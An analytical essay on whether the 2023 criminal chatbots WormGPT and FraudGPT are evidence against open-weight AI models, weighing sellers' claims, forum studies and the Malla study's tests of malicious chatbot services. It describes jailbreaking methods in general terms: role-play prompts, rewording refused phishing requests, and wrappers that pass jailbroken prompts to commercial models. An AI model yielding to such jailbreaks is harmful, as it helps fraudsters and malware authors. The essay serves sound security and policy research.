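# WormGPT and FraudGPT as evidence in the debate over open-weight AI models

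## What was sold in 2023, and what the first reports showed

WormGPT and FraudGPT were chatbots that sellers advertised to criminals on hacking forums and Telegram in the summer of 2023. The sellers offered roughly what ChatGPT did, but without the refusals, so a buyer could expect to get a fraudulent email or malicious software on request. WormGPT's seller said that it ran on GPT-J, a language model that anyone can download for free. Both products were off the market by mid-August, but people who argue over whether AI developers should publish their models still cite them as examples of what criminals do with published ones. Those who cite them this way make three separate assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the products worked, that they needed a downloadable model to work, and that withholding such models would have prevented some harm.

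A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values come from training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot monitor what they do with it or take the file back. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, which allows the developer to monitor use and cut off accounts. The models behind ChatGPT in 2023 were closed.

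Criminals can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its behaviour. They can also jailbreak a closed model with a prompt that gets it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes an early jailbreak that asked ChatGPT to play a different AI that had no rules and was free to write phishing emails. A seller can build such a prompt into a wrapper, a product that adds the jailbreak to customers' requests and passes them to someone else's model, called the backend. Customers cannot tell from the answers which model wrote them. A criminal chatbot whose backend is a jailbroken ChatGPT does not depend on open weights.

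WormGPT became famous for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. Warminsky explains in *By criminals, for criminals* that the money is most often sent by wire transfer.

### GPT-J before WormGPT

EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J, began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open replica of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access only through a programming interface. In June 2021 EleutherAI released the code and weights for GPT-J, which had six billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. One of its developers, Aran Komatsuzaki, said it could in principle run on any hardware with a little more than 12 gigabytes of memory, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021).

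People raised the prospect of misuse at once. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, wondered whether Google, which had supplied computing power for the project, wanted language models to "proliferate on the open internet". EleutherAI defended release in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, arguing that many well-funded organisations were already building such systems, that keeping them from bad actors was "futile", and that wider study of them was the best option left.

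EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, describes a system trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 402 billion tokens of mostly English text. The developers add that they had not fine-tuned it for uses such as commercial chatbots. It would therefore not respond as ChatGPT does, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model towards following instructions. The developers warn that GPT-J may produce harmful or offensive text, and they advise having a person filter its output.

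Chatbots learn to refuse in that later stage of training. GPT-J never went through it, so it had no refusal training to remove, though the card does not state this explicitly. Press accounts often suggested otherwise. DailyAI's *FraudGPT and the rise of new AI-powered cybercrime tools*, for instance, describes WormGPT as GPT-J "with the guardrails stripped out". If WormGPT did run on GPT-J, its makers had to add to the model rather than strip anything out, because a raw text predictor is a poor assistant for any user, honest or not.

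A legitimate project from the same spring gives a fairly clear idea of how much work it took to turn GPT-J, EleutherAI's six-billion-parameter model, into a chatbot. In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) asked the model for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe. It produced invented dialogue, including the advice that "You should never try to write a love letter to a dead person." They then trained it for 30 minutes on one machine, using about 50,000 questions and answers from Stanford's Alpaca project, and the tuned model wrote the letter. Conover and colleagues stressed that the change in behaviour was striking, not the quality of the prose. A small group of programmers could certainly have turned GPT-J into a compliant chatbot by mid-2023, but this doesn't show whether WormGPT's makers did so.

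### WormGPT

A user of Hack Forums, a large English-language site where hacking tools are widely traded, announced WormGPT as a work in progress in March 2023. Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, a study of criminal forums for the security company Trend Micro, dates the public release to June. The seller called himself Last. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* dates his launch post to 28 June and a second advertisement, on the Russian-language forum Exploit, to 14 July. SlashNext, an email security firm, published the first report on WormGPT on 13 July. Last stopped selling it on 8 or 9 August, blaming the publicity.

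The reported prices differ. Sancho and Ciancaglini found €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private installation. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, gave a range of €500 to €5,000 in Krebs on Security (2023), which would match their figures if he left out the monthly rate and rounded the yearly one. Outpost24 also found a second vendor, darkstux, probably the developer, who asked $90 a month or $850 a year. Last told his customers that anyone selling outside his two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer.

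SlashNext's report did the most to make WormGPT known. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* is a syndicated copy in the original wording. Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with SlashNext, wrote the report after gaining access to the tool through a forum. He mentioned tests meant to assess WormGPT's dangers "comprehensively" but described only one, in which he instructed it to write an email pressuring an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT with no ethical boundaries*, the supposed sender was the target company's own chief executive. Kelley showed one email and judged it himself, calling it "remarkably persuasive but also strategically cunning". He did not mention trying it on anyone, and he did not compare it with any other text, such as a lure written by a person or ChatGPT's answer to a similar request. The post ends with an offer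 to demonstrate SlashNext's product. The security company Varonis now hosts a lightly reworded version, Varonis' *WormGPT*, updated in October 2025, with the same test, much the same verdict and its own sales pitch.

The most quoted finding about WormGPT is therefore one person's impression of one email, and that person had a stake in the matter, though none of this shows that the email was fake or Kelley's opinion dishonest. Two people who commented under Krebs's article, which reproduced the email, thought it had all the usual signs of phishing. Neither they nor Kelley measured anything, so their opinions deserve about equal weight.

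The first criminal quoted in Kelley's post recommended polishing a fraudulent email by writing it in one's own language, translating it and then feeding it to ChatGPT. Later accounts mostly left this out. A fraudster who needed help across languages would have found GPT-J a weak substitute for ChatGPT, because EleutherAI had trained it on English and described it as unsuitable for translation.

In *WormGPT and FraudGPT*, an analyst at the security firm LevelBlue attempted the comparison that Kelley had left out, but without access to WormGPT. The analyst gave ChatGPT the requests shown in the advertisements and in SlashNext's screenshot. ChatGPT refused to write the phishing email when asked outright, but after some rewording it wrote one that the analyst considered usable. It also wrote a Python script to the specification in WormGPT's malware example once the request sounded legitimate.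 Openly malicious requests still failed. The analyst saw "not much difference" between the two tools on these samples, but conceded that the seller's pictures might be fakes.

Krebs traced Last's old forum names to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. In an interview published on 8 August, Morais said that about 200 customers had paid so far and that only 30 to 35 percent of the work was his own. He said the service had used the six-billion-parameter GPT-J since its launch, but he would not discuss where its models came from. He also said that anyone who tested WormGPT could see that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". He said its advantage was a large dataset, which he did not describe.

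By then Morais had also blocked requests about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He was still working on restrictions for business email compromise, where WormGPT gave mostly incomplete answers. Meanwhile Last was telling users of Exploit that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss, so the restrictions may have been meant for the press. Morais could impose them because ordinary subscribers never had the weights. They used WormGPT through his service, much as ChatGPT's users go through OpenAI's, and he could change the terms overnight. If the backend was GPT-J, these were also the first refusals built into the product.

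One sign besides Kelley's screenshot suggests that the advertisements were for a working chatbot. On 21 July, a careless customer posted the address of WormGPT's interface. The interface required no password, and Outpost24 reports that anyone with the address could talk to WormGPT for free.

### FraudGPT

The evidence for FraudGPT is thinner. The security company Netenrich announced its discovery on 25 July, three days after the first advertisements it had seen on Telegram. The seller went by CanadianKingpin12. Netenrich's *FraudGPT* reproduces his list of features: malicious code, undetectable malware, phishing pages, scam letters, searches for leaks and vulnerabilities, and "non-VBV bins", which are ranges of payment-card numbers that don't trigger an extra identity check. The list ends with "3,000+ confirmed sales/reviews". Subscriptions ranged from $200 a month to $1,700 a year.

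News outlets repeated the sales figure, usually as the seller's claim. It is very unlikely to be a count of FraudGPT sales, because FraudGPT had been on sale for three days. Outpost24 found a fuller version of the claim in another of the seller's posts, where he describes himself as a top vendor since 2019 across half a dozen criminal marketplaces, "with a track record of over 3,000+ confirmed sales". The number seems to be his total for everything he had ever sold. He also said that he had not helped build the chatbot and only connected buyers to its source.

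Netenrich's researchers inferred what FraudGPT could do from "the promoted content", meaning the seller's own text and screenshots. They did not describe any test of the product or name its underlying model. Three weeks later, The Sociable's *FraudGPT* (2023) included the statement that Netenrich had "purchased and tested" the tool, but nothing in Netenrich's own account supports this.

FraudGPT's price varied more than WormGPT's. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw $90 a month on the seller's Telegram channel, less than half of Netenrich's figure. LevelBlue recorded prices from $800 to $1,700 for a year, and its analyst could not tell whether marketplace rules, greed or imitators explained the spread. Within days the same seller was also offering DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. On 3 August he began deleting his posts about all of them and his demonstration videos.

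Outside experts were unimpressed even at the time. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium said in SC Media's *New AI phishing tool FraudGPT tied to same group behind WormGPT* that the samples in the advertisements differed little from what ChatGPT would produce with minor workarounds. She suspected "a lot of hot air to scam script kiddies out of cash" (script kiddies are novices who run attack tools they don't understand). The headline links the two products because John Bambenek of Netenrich thought one actor probably ran both. Outpost24 looked for a direct connection and found none. It found only a Telegram profile that combined the FraudGPT seller's name with the WormGPT seller's picture, which a third party had probably created to cheat buyers.

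### Victims, buyers and backends

Case reports like these can show that somebody advertised a product and, for WormGPT, that it produced an invoice email on request, but they describe no victims. Bambenek told SC Media that Netenrich knew of no active attacks with FraudGPT, and he cautioned in *Netenrich Tracks Emergence of FraudGPT AI Bot that Accelerates Cyberattacks* (Gately, 2023) that the existence of such tools did not mean criminals would use them. Kelley, quoted in Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023), found it "difficult to accurately gauge the true impact", though he expected the tools to make crime easier for beginners.

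Fraud takes more than a persuasive email. Kumar and Allen's *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* drew on a year of messages that the internet company Cloudflare had scanned for its customers. Of the business email compromise attacks involving $10,000 or more, 80% used compromised accounts, and three-quarters of those hijacked an existing email thread. The fraudster needs access to a real invoice to imitate and a moment when the payment looks due, and a language model supplies neither. Cloudflare sells email security and has a reason to sound reassuring, but the point about access holds regardless. Criminals have since used AI for invoice fraud. In a case that Microsoft (2026) described, the attackers forged an earlier exchange with the target company's chief executive, and the signs of forgery were missing header data and odd formatting rather than bad English.

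The number of buyers is also uncertain. Nobody audited Morais's figure of about 200 for WormGPT, and there is no usable figure for FraudGPT.

The connection with open weights depends on which models the tools ran on, and every account of WormGPT's model traces back to its seller. Kelley stated as fact that WormGPT used GPT-J, but wrote only that it was "allegedly" trained on malware data. He did not explain why he was more certain of the first claim. The obvious source is Last, who had been posting about his model on the forums that July. Sancho and Ciancaglini considered WormGPT "most likely the only example of an actual custom LLM" on Hack Forums, but they relied on Morais's interview with Krebs to identify the model. In 2025 the research group Unit 42 still qualified the claim with "reportedly".

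He may well have been telling the truth. GPT-J, a small model from 2021, is an odd thing to boast about, and the Dolly project had shown how easily it could be tuned. But he had a commercial reason to claim a model of his own, because he was telling forum users that rival products built on ChatGPT jailbreaks were unreliable. Some of his advertising also doesn't fit GPT-J well. He promised unlimited characters, but GPT-J can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words. He also promised support for "multiple AI models" and, in the more expensive second version, the ability to switch between them. Additional software could explain the unlimited characters, but the other promises suggest that GPT-J was at most part of what some customers were using.

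No seller's claim identifies the model behind FraudGPT, and The Hacker News wrote in July 2023 that it was not known. Bitdefender's *Malicious ChatGPT derivative FraudGPT fuels dark web crime* guessed that it was a modified ChatGPT, and The Strategist's *Malicious AI arrives on the dark web* guessed GPT-3. Sancho and Ciancaglini could find no concrete proof that FraudGPT worked. They thought it was most likely a wrapper that used stolen accounts to send jailbroken prompts to ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which, like GPT-3, are closed models.

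## What sellers and buyers said on criminal forums

Posts on criminal forums are the closest thing to customer reviews of WormGPT and FraudGPT. Sellers advertise there and buyers complain, and researchers can read the open forums without buying anything. The posts show how much interest a product attracted and what people thought of it. They are weaker evidence of which model it ran on, because most posters knew only what the seller had told them.

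### Custom models and wrappers

Sancho and Ciancaglini followed Hack Forums and several Telegram channels for Trend Micro in the summer of 2023. They gave no post counts and did not explain how they chose what to read, so their conclusions are the informed opinions of two specialists. They thought WormGPT was probably the only custom model on Hack Forums, relying largely on its author's word but also on a comparison with rivals that showed little sign of being custom models. A user who tried Evil-GPT, a $10 rival, reported that it seemed to need an OpenAI API key. For WolfGPT, another rival, the two researchers could find only one screenshot and some code for a ChatGPT wrapper that may have been unrelated.

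They called their account of FraudGPT a hypothesis. One reason for it was that the same Telegram channel was offering four criminal chatbots at once. They argued that WormGPT had taken a team months to develop, and that four separate models would have multiplied the work and the computing bills. They also found only the seller's promotional material and demonstration videos on other forums. One of the four chatbots, DarkGPT, cost $200 for lifetime access, a price they thought would fit a script for jailbreaking ChatGPT.

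Cost is a good reason to doubt that four models were built from scratch, but a weaker reason to doubt that one freely downloadable model was sold under four names, since GPT-J was quick to tune. If FraudGPT worked at all, it was still most likely a wrapper, though it could have run on an open-weight model.

Sancho and Ciancaglini also found no meaningful discussion on the forums of Llama, Alpaca or Falcon, the best-known downloadable models of the time. In most conversations about AI, users discussed ways around ChatGPT's refusals or asked for a criminal alternative to it. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought criminals had no real need for their own model because ChatGPT already worked well enough.

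Trend Micro's researchers, who now publish as TrendAI, looked again eight months later. Their *Back to the Hype* reported that criminals seemed to have given up training models and were selling "jailbreak-as-a-service", meaning an anonymous connection to a commercial model with a jailbreak prompt that the seller kept up to date. The seller of BlackhatGPT presented it as a new model, but his demonstration video showed a web address. The researchers followed the address to a page that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI. They now listed FraudGPT as possibly a scam.

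They said WormGPT had no successor partly because training a new model from scratch was expensive. This does not quite fit, because WormGPT's author claimed only to have fine-tuned a free model. Their other reason, that jailbreaking was simpler and still worked, is more convincing. They added that better open models and cheaper fine-tuning made another attempt increasingly feasible.

By mid-2024, the WormGPT name was back in use, with three versions on sale. In *Surging Hype*, Sancho and Ciancaglini could not tell whether these continued the old project or only borrowed its reputation. In their next report, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which covers the market to the end of 2025, they thought it extremely unlikely that any of the newer services shared anything with the original. News of "WormGPT" from these later years is therefore almost certainly about a different product.

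The same update found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure, and sellers were still exploiting commercial ones. Some commercial models have open weights, however. One of the examples, a free wrapper called KawaiiGPT, relies on Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi K2, and the developers of the last two publish their weights. A wrapper's author can use such a model through someone else's service without downloading it.

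Sellers have continued to relabel ordinary models as hacking AI. In *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (December 2026), the Russian newspaper Vedomosti cited experts who said that buyers of supposed hacking AI were overpaying for ordinary, safe models. But *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had found a subscription service called Luciferus that could generate malware.

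### Complaints and indifference

*Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, which Sophos published in November 2023, covers four forums. Exploit and XSS are long-established Russian-language sites. Breach Forums specialised in stolen data, and Hack Forums has a reputation for attracting novices. On two of the forums, Sophos researchers found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. They described the work as exploratory and warned that four forums could not represent all criminals. Sophos sells protection against cybercrime, so it had no obvious commercial reason to report so little interest in AI.

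Many of the AI posts they did find offered stolen ChatGPT accounts or shared jailbreaks that were already public. The administrator of the forum XSS had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to build a chatbot for its members, and the chatbot refused to tell one of them how to write malware.

Reactions to the criminal chatbots ranged from enthusiasm to hostility. After WormGPT closed, one Hack Forums customer complained that his licence had stopped working, and users there and on XSS alleged that it had been a scam. Others said the same of FraudGPT. These accusations do not settle whether either chatbot worked, since someone who had paid for a year of WormGPT and lost it within weeks had reason to complain even if it wrote well. But they suggest that WormGPT had a poor reputation among its intended users. Sophos concluded that the extent of its role in real attacks was unknown.

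A year later, little had changed. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported fewer than 150 posts about language models in twelve months on one prominent Russian-language forum. The same forum had more than 1,000 posts on cryptocurrency and over 600 threads selling or seeking access to hacked networks. Sophos had counted ten criminal or supposedly criminal chatbots in 2023, and now found three new ones. The link for one did not work, and a forum user dismissed another as no different from normal ChatGPT. The third, NanoGPT, was apparently unfinished, but its developer said it used GPT-J's architecture, which makes it a rare sign of anyone following WormGPT's example. A few criminals had started using AI for spam and to research targets, mostly to save time.

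By June 2026, when Sophos published *AI in the underground*, AI had become a prominent topic on the forums. Sellers were offering cut-price access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and recruiters were advertising for people who could write prompts. Sophos had not validated sellers' claims about what their tools could do. In TechRadar's *In 2026 cybercrime has reached a point of total convergence* (2026), the security company Flashpoint reports that mentions of AI on criminal forums rose from roughly 360,000 to more than six million in late 2025. Every advertisement and reposted news story adds to that count, so it is a poor guide to how many people had a tool that worked.

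### The developers' closing statement

When WormGPT's developers closed the service, they posted a statement on the forums, which Sophos reproduced. They called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone using a well-known jailbreak could get "the same, if not better, results".

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes what is evidently a longer version, with the product's name removed and the wording altered to protect forum users. The paper dates it to the second quarter of 2024, long after WormGPT had closed, so it may be a later repost. In it, the developers add that anyone who knows the product runs on GPT-J can use the same uncensored model and get similar results.

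These people had a motive to play the product down. Krebs on Security had just published an interview with its creator under his real name, and the police might have taken less interest in WormGPT if it sounded harmless. The seller had called ChatGPT jailbreaks unreliable while he still had subscriptions to sell. Neither statement deserves much trust on its own, because each suited him when he made it.

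Other evidence also supports the comparison with ChatGPT. According to Hughes and colleagues, the more critical forum members had been making the same point before the developers conceded it. LevelBlue's test of ChatGPT also supported it. On this evidence, WormGPT's customers were probably paying for convenience, since they could have jailbroken a closed model or, with more effort, downloaded an open one.

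### The search for satisfied users

The fullest study of the forums comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which maintains CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. They kept the 97,895 threads that contained at least one of their search terms, which included "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". The count is a poor measure of how much criminals discuss AI, because a single post containing the word "model" was enough to include a whole thread.

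The researchers first used a topic model, which is software that groups similar texts. It produced 122 topics. They identified 11 of these as about AI, and within them never saw more than 100 threads a month. The true number is probably higher, because when they checked the model against six boards devoted to AI, it had failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic. The model also put WormGPT and jailbreaks into one topic, so the result cannot separate interest in open-weight products from interest in getting around ChatGPT's refusals.

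A simple search for product names avoids both problems. ChatGPT had the most threads throughout the period. WormGPT appeared in small bursts, with fewer than 25 threads at any time, which is very few for a product with so much press coverage.

Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. They had drawn 600 of the threads at random, half of them spread across the topics. A language model running on their own computers had picked the other 2,603 by looking for "vibe coding", which means producing software by describing it to a chatbot, and for its criminal equivalent. About four-fifths of the threads they read closely therefore came from a search for talk about programming, and a satisfied user of WormGPT's email-writing would be more likely to turn up elsewhere. The researchers warn that the threads the model picked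 would have been misleading without the random ones.

The researchers use "Dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise as unrestricted and often as specially trained for crime. Most discussion of these products consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Some people posted excitedly that a chatbot would discuss illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. Others reported that the tools needed a good deal of expert guidance to produce usable code. The researchers saw "no significant evidence of users describing success" with these chatbots, either for learning or for helping beginners build working tools.

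Their explanation is that beginners had little use for such help. Ready-made scripts already circulate on the forums, some of them free, and newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. People who could already program found chatbots useful, but mainly for routine work that needed no jailbreak. The findings of this later study, which has far more data, are hard to reconcile with Sancho and Ciancaglini's 2023 conclusion that AI had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal.

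*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, partly supports this. It divides fraud discussions into six stages and finds that AI came up mostly in the early ones, where people discuss tools and techniques. The stages of carrying out a fraud and extracting the money accounted for only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000.

Hughes and colleagues found criminals putting AI to practical use, generally through mainstream products. Forum users used it to mass-produce web pages for advertising money, run social media bots and add generated text, images and voices to romance scams. Many of these schemes earn little from each attempt and already depended on automation before chatbots existed.

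Discussion of Dark AI has declined since early 2024, although developers kept advertising new products until late that year. The decline alone does little to show that the products failed. The researchers saw a similar fall in threads about writing articles with AI, and they suggest that people may have had less to ask once the methods they shared began to work. Unlike those threads, discussion of the criminal chatbots did not include earlier reports of success.

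Much of the conversation moved to jailbreaking mainstream models and became more frustrated. From late 2024, users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many said that DeepSeek refused less than the American models. Others began sharing jailbreaks for open models that they could run offline. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a jailbreak that works on it keeps working. But these models were slower and much weaker, and they needed substantial hardware.

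Hughes and colleagues regard these complaints as compelling evidence that guardrails, the measures developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners. However, people whose jailbreaks still worked had less reason to complain. Even so, the complaints are consistent with the market in jailbreaks that Trend Micro described, since customers are unlikely to pay for something they can easily find.

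In 2023, WormGPT had little to offer while ChatGPT was easy to jailbreak. Uncensored open models become more attractive as closed models become harder to misuse, especially if the open models also improve. The forum users' low opinion of open models dates from 2025 or earlier. Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) judged both frontier and open-weight models capable enough for people to delegate engineering work to them.

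### People who do not post

Hughes and colleagues accept that criminals who make money with a chatbot have good reason to keep quiet about it, and that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. But they argue that success leaves evidence even when individuals are discreet. AI is a fashionable subject, so anyone who could demonstrate a reliable method would gain status and customers, and others would then sell guides, adaptations and support. The researchers found almost no such evidence for the criminal chatbots, and much more where AI was changing how people worked.

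This is a good answer for WormGPT itself, because its seller had a strong reason to want customers' praise on the forum where he advertised. It is weaker for someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it alone, since that person has no supplier to review, no account to lose, and may have nothing to sell. Such private use is central to the argument over open weights, but it would leave little trace on forums.

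Hughes and colleagues say that their data offer little direct insight into AI-assisted fraud against companies, the crime that made WormGPT famous, which appears to be the work of more professional groups. Their sample leaves out invitation-only forums and the larger criminal organisations. Sophos had found in its second survey that forum users remained doubtful about AI, while Chinese-language gangs running long investment frauds often used it to generate text and images.

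State-linked groups have even less need for the chatbots sold on criminal forums. Ciancaglini and Sancho discuss an espionage campaign in which a group with suspected links to China used Claude, a closed model. They also describe malware that sent requests to a model hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed that malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28.

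## What researchers found when they bought and tested such services

Researchers can usually learn more about how well a criminal chatbot writes, and which model is behind it, by obtaining the product than by reading forum posts. The largest attempt was *Malla* (2024), for which Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dated November 2022 to October 2023. "Malla" is their abbreviation of "malicious LLM applications", where LLM means large language model. They found 14 commercial services in the listings. They also found 198 free chatbots, which they call projects, on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model and share it.

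The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, seven by paying and two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access, so all of the study's quality tests were of other products.

### Attempts to buy WormGPT and FraudGPT

The researchers may not have been dealing with WormGPT's makers. The storefront they cite was titled "Wormgpt v4 is here!", but Last, who had warned his customers about resellers and scammers, had been advertising a second version that summer. Several forum users also reported paying for WormGPT and getting nothing. This is weak evidence about the original product, which Kelley had used.

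The evidence for FraudGPT is weaker than for WormGPT, because two later attempts to see it also failed. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes the first. After long negotiations, CanadianKingpin12 gave Talos a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" of his own login page. Talos concluded that he had no working product, and several other victims confirmed that he had cheated them too. In early 2025 the security company Forescout asked a FraudGPT vendor for a demonstration. He refused, and his earlier activity suggested that he might be a scammer.

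Rapid7, another security company, nevertheless described FraudGPT in 2026 as a staple of the underground economy that had become a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. That would fit Sancho and Ciancaglini's guess in 2023. But none of the three teams that tried to get FraudGPT saw it answer a prompt. A seller with nothing to deliver in 2025 could have had a product in 2023, though the only evidence for one is still his own advertising.

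### The payments to WormGPT

Payments in Bitcoin and Ethereum are public. Lin and colleagues identified one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address as WormGPT's. They counted 84 payments to these addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023, which they valued at $28,325 in total.

Morais, WormGPT's developer, had claimed about 200 paying customers by 8 August. The 84 payments on record came from at most 84 customers, or fewer if anyone renewed. He may have exaggerated or taken money in other ways. The record also starts three weeks after the launch, so it could miss the first buyers.

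The payments continued for about five weeks after he stopped selling, which is harder to explain. The researchers noted that one service had announced its closure, blaming media pressure, while its storefront stayed open. If that storefront was WormGPT's, some of the later payers probably received nothing, like the researchers. If an impostor ran it, part of the $28,325 may be money that someone made just by using the WormGPT name.

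The sum is also doubtful. The 57 Ethereum payments come to only $1,542, or about $27 each, far below any price reported for WormGPT. The January 2024 version of *Malla* also lists the amounts as 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. The stated dollar values would require a bitcoin price of about $111,000, roughly four times the actual price that summer, and an ether price of about $640, well under half the actual price, so either the coin amounts or the dollar values must be wrong. If the coin amounts are correct, WormGPT's two addresses took in about $11,000, and the average Ethereum payment was around $70, much closer to a month's subscription. Even the researchers' higher figure, which they called "staggering", would be a modest return for a team that had worked on the product for months.

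### How good the output was

Lin and colleagues tested the nine services they had with 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, putting each request to every service three times. They then used software to check whether the code compiled into a runnable program, whether the emails were readable and whether common security tools flagged the results.

The services varied widely in quality, and price was a poor guide to it. About two-thirds of the malicious code from EscapeGPT and DarkGPT compiled, compared with 5% from XXXGPT. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did badly at almost everything, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and was among the better services.

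To test whether code that compiled would also work, the researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a system that call centres use, and set up a vulnerable copy to attack. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. When the researchers tried these programs and 17 others on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application for teaching, seven succeeded. The services could evidently produce textbook attacks but not adapt one to a particular piece of real software.

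The detection results were more worrying. VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, flagged none of EscapeGPT's compilable code and only one sample of DarkGPT's. Two security professionals then examined 30 programs, from both services and projects, that had compiled and passed the scan. They judged 26 to be malicious, including some that deleted files or stole browser cookies. A beginner could therefore have obtained simple malware that scanners missed. However, antivirus products rely partly on recognising files they have seen before, so any new program is harder to detect, and the researchers did not run the same test on new malware written by people. Andy Piazza of Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, gave a different impression in CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*. He said that most malware written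 by language models was easy to detect in the company's internal tests.

Phishing is closer to what made WormGPT famous. Lin and colleagues showed 83 American adults genuine emails, phishing emails from before ChatGPT and phishing emails written by the criminal chatbots. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, against 69% of the older ones. For fake websites the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were generally suspicious, and also mistook well over a third of the genuine emails for phishing.

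This is some evidence against the idea that criminal chatbots wrote unusually persuasive lures, but it does not show that language models write worse than fraudsters. About three-quarters of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded personal information or money, compared with 30% of the older ones, which more often invited the reader to get in touch or open a document. Participants may have been reacting to the type of request, which came from the sellers' sample prompts, rather than the writing. The researchers also removed sender addresses and links, which people normally check. None of the emails was part of a real exchange between a company and its supplier, so the survey provides little evidence about invoice fraud.

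Finally, the researchers looked for the services' output in real attacks and found no match. They searched VirusTotal's records for the exact programs they had generated, and compared the generated phishing text and pages with 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages. This was a weak test, because criminals could have used all nine services regularly without leaving a match. A language model gives different answers to the same request, changing a single character is enough to defeat an exact search, and 71 emails is a very small sample.

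### Open and closed backends in 2023

Of the 198 free projects, 196 ran on closed models: 174 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, six on GPT-4 and 16 on versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model built for role-play. The high share of closed models partly reflects where the researchers looked, because Poe and FlowGPT mainly offered closed models. The open-weight Llama 2 was also available, but none of the projects used it.

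The paid services are better evidence of which models sellers chose when they could use any model. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind seven of these services.

| Service | Backend | Weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Closed | Source code |
| WolfGPT | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Closed | Source code |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Closed | Claim on its chat page; classifier |
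| BadGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | Network traffic |
| XXXGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | Hosting page |
| EscapeGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | Network traffic; classifier |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Open | Link in its code repository; classifier |

The researchers trained the classifier, a program for identifying which model produced an answer, on 15,114 answers from six candidate models. In tests it was right about 87% of the time. It could only choose among those six, but its results for all three services agreed with the other evidence. GPT-J was one of the candidates, and the classifier did not pick it for any of the three services.

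Two more services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were just jailbreak prompts that buyers could use on an existing chatbot. They cost ten of Hack Forums' own tokens. The researchers never obtained the remaining five, which include WormGPT and FraudGPT. Of the seven services whose underlying model was identified, six depended on OpenAI and one on open weights.

The paper can easily give readers a different impression, because it says that criminals frequently used "uncensored" models. The researchers apply this word to any model that will produce harmful material without filtering, including the open models Luna and Pygmalion and OpenAI's closed Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, took the word to mean open-source models with few safety checks, which made the study sound like stronger evidence against open release than it is.

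The study offers slight support for Morais's claim that WormGPT was not a jailbroken GPT-3.5. The researchers compared code from the services, some of it taken from advertisements, with code that publicly known jailbreaks had obtained from GPT-3.5. On average, the code from every other service in the comparison was more similar to the GPT-3.5 code than to the other services' code. WormGPT's code was slightly less similar to the GPT-3.5 code (0.162) than to the other services' code (0.170), on a scale where 1 means identical. But the difference is tiny, and the seller had chosen which WormGPT code to display.

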